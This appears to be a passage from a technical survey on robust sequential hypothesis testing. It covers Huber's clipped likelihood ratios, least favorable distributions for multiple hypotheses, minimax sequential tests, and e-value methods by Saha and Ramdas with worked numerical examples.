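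In the sequential version of Huber's clipped test, 10% contamination reduces the factor of 6 to 2.84. If the statistician still stops at a lead of two, the probability of either error can be as high as 11%. Waiting for a lead of three lowers this limit to 4.2%, and a lead of four lowers it to 1.5%. These figures are easy to calculate because the lead changes by at most one at a time. Huber had left open how to find the thresholds for a stated error rate, which is harder with continuous measurements because the product can overshoot a threshold by varying amounts.

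He also left open how long the test may take. His least favorable pair gives the worst case for the errors, but not always for the length. Suppose P₁ is the nominal model and the test stops at a lead of two. Under Q₁, where the contamination always produces outcome 1, the test takes 4.5 observations on average. Contamination that depends on the earlier observations can prolong it. When outcome 1 is already ahead by one, another would end the test, so the contamination produces the neutral outcome 2 instead. This raises the average to 4.8. Saha and Ramdas cite a 1985 result by Quang that Huber's pair is also the worst case for the expected length in the limit where the two hypotheses approach each other and the contamination shrinks.

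### Three hypotheses

The least favorable distributions for two hypotheses do not extend to three when the hypotheses are neighborhoods. With three, the true hypothesis can be mistaken for either of the other two, and a distribution that makes one mistake more likely may make the other less likely. Adding a third hypothesis changes little when the models are exact, because the statistician still multiplies each hypothesis's likelihood by a weight for how serious it would be to miss it and chooses the largest product.

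For example, take P₀ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), P₁ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and P₂ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), with 10% contamination. Putting all the contamination of P₀ on outcome 2 makes it look more like P₁ and gives (0.54, 0.28, 0.18). Putting it all on outcome 3 makes P₀ look more like P₂ and gives (0.54, 0.18, 0.28). Outcomes 2 and 3 each have an upper probability of 0.28, but no single distribution in the neighborhood attains both.

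Suppose the statistician makes three observations and picks the hypothesis that favors the most frequent outcome, choosing at random if all three outcomes differ. If P₀ is the nominal model and the contaminating distribution is the same for every observation, her error probability is at most 38.6%. If contaminated observations instead take whichever wrong outcome is ahead so far, it rises to 39.5%. This increase could not occur with two hypotheses under Huber and Strassen's conditions, where adapting the contamination to earlier observations does not raise the maximum error probability.

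Huber and Strassen's pair of distributions is the closest by every measure in a family of similarity measures. Fauß and colleagues explain the difficulty by noting that this family becomes much larger for three or more distributions, and that no choice of distributions from useful neighborhoods is closest by all of its measures. They illustrate this with three normal distributions that have standard deviation 2, centers 3 apart and 25% contamination. They measure similarity by a weighted sum of two relative entropies, and the closest distributions change visibly with the weights. The least favorable distributions therefore depend on the cost function, and solving the problem for one observation no longer solves it for many.

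A common workaround is to run a separate robust test for each pair of hypotheses, with its own least favorable pair. Such procedures tolerate contamination in practice, but Fauß and colleagues point out that they do not necessarily have a worst-case guarantee. If the data come from the neighborhood of P₂, the test between P₀ and P₁ is applied to data it was not designed to handle.

### Worst cases that change during the test

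If the statistician may choose when to stop, an exact minimax solution becomes possible again. Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2018), in *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, gave sufficient conditions for it, which cover dependent as well as independent observations. They consider a cost equal to the expected number of observations plus a weighted sum of the error probabilities. If z stands for the likelihood ratios of the hypotheses so far, the smallest achievable cost from that point on is

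ρ(z) = min{g(z), 1 + D(z)},

where g(z) is the expected cost of the errors if she stops now, 1 is the price of another observation, and D(z) is the expected cost after that observation. This is a Bellman equation like those in robust planning, with z as the state and no discounting. Nature chooses the distribution of each new observation separately, so the sets are rectangular.

For a known function ρ, D(z) is one particular measure of the similarity of the hypotheses, in which the current likelihood ratios act as weights. At each stage nature only has to make the distributions similar by this one measure, and that problem has a solution. The test then works as follows:

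1. Find the members of the neighborhoods that make D(z) largest for the current z. These are the least favorable distributions for the next observation.
2. If stopping now costs no more than 1 + D(z), stop and choose the hypothesis with the largest weighted likelihood ratio.
3. Otherwise take an observation, update the ratios using the distributions from step 1, and start again.

The survey's numerical example resembles the monitoring of a machine. Observations lie between −1 and 1. In normal operation they have a uniform distribution, which the statistician knows exactly. Under two kinds of fault they concentrate toward one end or the other, and she knows only a band in which each density lies. The test keeps the error probabilities at about 1% and minimizes the expected number of observations during normal operation.

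At the start, the least favorable distributions for the two faults are mirror images. Together they resemble the uniform distribution, and they coincide near 0. If the data begin to favor one fault, this symmetry disappears. If the data strongly favor normal operation, both fault distributions have as much probability as possible in their tails. This makes them less similar to each other but makes the pair harder to distinguish from normal operation. Hypotheses that the data have nearly ruled out have small weights and hardly affect the worst case.

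Fauß and colleagues say this dependence on the data is, in a sense, "a violation of the ideas underlying the minimax principle". In their account, a minimax procedure can be worked out entirely before the data arrive, whereas the sequential test is partly adaptive because ρ is fixed beforehand but the likelihood ratios change. The test is still minimax in Wald's sense, because its rule specifies in advance what to do after every possible sequence of observations, and the bound on its expected cost holds for every distribution in the sets. But an engineer can no longer make an existing test robust by clipping its likelihood ratio at two fixed limits.

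The computation is also heavy, because one has to find ρ as a function of all the likelihood ratios. With 100 grid values per ratio, a problem with two ratios, like the example, has 10,000 grid points, and one with four has 100 million. The survey describes faster algorithms, including one that finds ρ by linear programming, but concludes that for now the extra complexity is justified only in special cases.

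### Thresholds from e-values

For two hypotheses, e-values offer a simpler solution to the missing thresholds. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. One can think of it as the payoff from a bet of 1 against the null. A gambler who starts with 1 and stakes her whole fortune on each new observation multiplies that fortune by an e-value each time. If the null hypothesis is true, none of these bets is favorable, even if she uses past data to choose them, so her expected final fortune is at most 1.

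Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this into a test. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is because a gambler who quits as soon as she reaches 1/α has an expected final fortune of at least 1/α times the probability that she gets there, and under the null hypothesis that expected fortune cannot exceed 1. A statistician who rejects the null at a fortune of 20 therefore has a false rejection rate of at most 5%, even if she checks the result after every observation and never fixes a sample size. Unlike Wald's test, this one stops only to reject, so under the null hypothesis it will usually run until she gives up.

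Huber's clipped ratio π = q₁/q₀ is already an e-value for his neighborhoods. Its expectation under Q₀ is 1, the total probability of Q₁, and by stochastic dominance no other member of the null neighborhood gives a larger expectation. The threshold, which Huber did not supply, can therefore be 1/α, or 20 for a 5% test. In the first example, the product passes 20 when outcome 3 leads outcome 1 by three, which eventually happens with probability (0.19/0.54)³, or 4.4%, under Q₀. The unclipped product passes 20 at a lead of two, which eventually happens with probability 12% under Q₀, more than twice the test's nominal level of 5%.

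Under the alternative, the gambler's fortune should grow quickly. Its growth rate is the average increase in its logarithm per observation, and dividing log(1/α) by this rate gives approximately the number of observations needed. If E is any e-value for the null neighborhood, then Jensen's inequality gives

E_{Q₁}[log E] ≤ E_{Q₁}[log(q₁/q₀)],

because the difference between the two sides is at most log E_{Q₀}[E], which cannot be positive. The right-hand side is the relative entropy of Q₁ with respect to Q₀. By stochastic dominance, π grows at least this fast under every other member of the alternative. So no e-value has a better growth rate in the worst case.

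Saha and Ramdas developed this approach in their 2024 paper on Huber-robust tests. Their original construction starts from the clipped ratio for contamination and makes it valid for the larger total variation neighborhood by dividing it by

E_{P₀}[π] + (c″ − c′)ε.

Moving a probability of at most ε can raise the expectation of π by no more than ε times its range, so the expectation of the quotient is at most 1. In the example with ε = 0.1, the divisor is 0.795 + 0.249 = 1.044. Saha and Ramdas at first didn't know whether the resulting growth rate was optimal, though they proved that it could not be far off. In this example, the worst-case rate is 0.270 per observation, whereas the least favorable pair for total variation achieves 0.275 without any division. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a general result since added to the earlier work, which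 is that for arbitrary null and alternative sets, a least favorable pair, if one exists, yields the e-value with the best worst-case growth rate.

The level also holds if the contamination depends on past data. Even if an adversary sees all earlier observations before choosing any member of the null neighborhood for the next one, the next factor has an expectation of at most 1 given the past, which is sufficient for Ville's inequality. The speed guarantee is narrower, since Saha and Ramdas derive the growth rate for independent observations from one fixed distribution.

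The method extends to hypotheses that contain many nominal models. If the alternative contains many, the statistician estimates one from past observations, for example with the median, and clips the ratio of the estimated model to the null model. If the null also contains many, she compares the estimate with the null model closest to it in relative entropy and enlarges the divisor to cover every null model. The test keeps its level without further assumptions, but the results on growth require the estimates to converge.

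Saha and Ramdas tested the method on normal data with mean 0 under the null and 1 under the alternative, mixed with very widely scattered observations from a Cauchy distribution:

- With 1% contamination of the null, the fortunes of the robust tests did not grow, while those of the ordinary tests fluctuated wildly.
- Under the alternative, with 0.1%, 1% or 10% contamination, the robust fortunes grew steadily, and faster when there was less contamination.
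- On clean data from the alternative, the robust tests approached the speed of the ordinary ones as ε decreased.
- In 5, 10 and 15 dimensions with 10% contamination, the robust fortune grew steadily and the ordinary one was unstable.

In the experiments with one-dimensional data, the curves are averages of only ten runs, so they illustrate the theorems but are weak evidence by themselves. A direct calculation gives a better idea of how much the robust test loses on clean data. The ordinary test gains 0.50 per observation and the robust test with ε = 0.01 gains 0.43, so the robust test needs about a sixth more observations.

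Least favorable pairs remain useful when the statistician cannot see the raw data. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) considers participants who protect their privacy by randomizing their answers before sending them. If each participant may send only one bit, the e-value that performs best in the worst case is a randomized version of the likelihood ratio of the least favorable pair.

### Adapting to an easier alternative

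A test designed for the worst alternative gains little when the true one is easier to detect. The 2026 paper by Saha and Ramdas measures this loss in an example with four categories. The nominal model P gives each a probability of 0.25, and the null hypothesis is the total variation neighborhood of P with radius 0.05. The least favorable pair also needs an alternative, which is the neighborhood of the same radius around (0.37, 0.13, 0.25, 0.25). The data come from a distribution S on the edge of that neighborhood. Each observation multiplies the fortune by the factor for its category:

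| Category | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model P | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True distribution S | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Factor, least favorable pair | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Factor, tester who knows S | 1.23 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1 |

The least favorable pair treats category 3 as neutral, because the worst alternative leaves its probability at 0.25. It also bets very cautiously on categories 1 and 2. Its growth rate under S is 0.015, whereas a tester who knows S can achieve 0.059 with bets that are still valid for the whole null neighborhood. That rate is

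Γ(S) = the smallest relative entropy of S with respect to any member of the null.

When S is true, a level-α test that is certain to reject eventually needs at least log(1/α)/Γ(S) observations on average. A test is instance-optimal if it approaches this bound whichever S is true, whereas a minimax test only has to do as well as possible for the hardest S.

Saha and Ramdas construct such a test for any nominal model P on d outcomes that gives each a positive probability. The null hypothesis is the total variation neighborhood of P with radius ε, and the alternative is everything outside it, so the statistician does not have to describe what she is looking for. Before each observation she estimates the probability Uᵢ of every outcome i from the data so far, adding 1 to each count so that no estimate is zero. If the estimated distribution lies in the null neighborhood, she does not bet. Otherwise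 the factor for outcome i is

Uᵢ/Pᵢ, clipped to lie between a and b,

where the limits solve

Σ max(aPᵢ − Uᵢ, 0) = aε and Σ max(Uᵢ − bPᵢ, 0) = bε.

This is Huber's clipping with an estimate in place of the fixed alternative. If U equals S in the example, the limits are a = 0.40 and b = 1.23, which give the last row of the table. The clipped ratio also equals U divided by the member of the null closest to U in relative entropy. It is an e-value for every U, so a poor estimate can slow the test but cannot increase its false rejection rate.

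The cost of learning has an explicit bound. Suppose somebody looks back at all n observations and picks the single set of valid factors that would have produced the largest fortune. The logarithm of that fortune exceeds the logarithm of the statistician's by at most

log C(n + d − 1, d − 1),

where C is the binomial coefficient. This bound on her regret holds for every sequence of data. For fixed d it grows only like log n, so the loss per observation vanishes. As α goes to 0, the expected number of observations becomes log(1/α)/Γ(S) to first order, the same as for the tester who knows S, provided that S gives every outcome a positive probability.

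At an ordinary α, having to learn S still delays rejection noticeably. In 10,000 simulated runs at the 5% level, the tester who knew S needed 53 observations on average, the adaptive test 98, and the test based on the least favorable pair 195. For d = 4 and n = 100 the regret bound is 12, but the stopping times suggest an actual loss of about 3, roughly equal to the log 20 that the test must accumulate to reject.

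If α stays fixed and S moves toward the edge of the null, Γ(S) goes to 0 and learning takes most of the time. For this case Saha and Ramdas add a second betting scheme that works in blocks of doubling length. After m observations it selects the outcomes that have been more frequent than P predicts, and during the next m it bets that one of them will occur. Its expected length is of order log log(1/Γ(S))/Γ(S), and no test that eventually rejects for every S outside the null can improve on this order uniformly. The statistician divides her initial fortune equally between the two schemes, so the logarithm of her fortune is at most log 2 lower than with the first scheme alone.

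If one leaves the estimates unnormalized, a new observation changes the ratio of only one outcome, so a balanced search tree can update the limits in time of order log d, using memory of order d. Sorting all the ratios after every observation would take time of order d log d. The least favorable pair needs only constant time per observation, since its factors never change.

The setting is much narrower than in the earlier paper. There are finitely many outcomes, the statistician knows P and ε exactly, and the results on speed assume independent observations from one distribution. The constants in the second scheme's bound depend on P, ε and d. Saha and Ramdas expect the statistical arguments to carry over to contamination and other convex neighborhoods on finitely many outcomes, but the fast algorithm and the formulas for the limits are specific to total variation.

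The simulation also uses an alternative much easier to detect than the worst one. If the data came from the least favorable alternative in the same example, (0.32, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), the growth rate would be only 0.0017, even for a tester who knew that distribution. A test based on the least favorable pair would need about 1,800 observations at the 5% level. For the adaptive scheme, the regret bound guarantees only that the expected logarithm of the fortune reaches log 20 after about 18,000 observations. The actual delay is probably shorter, since the bound was loose in the simulation. Still, a statistician who can describe the alternatives she cares about, and who worries most about those closest to the null, has good reason to keep Huber's pair.
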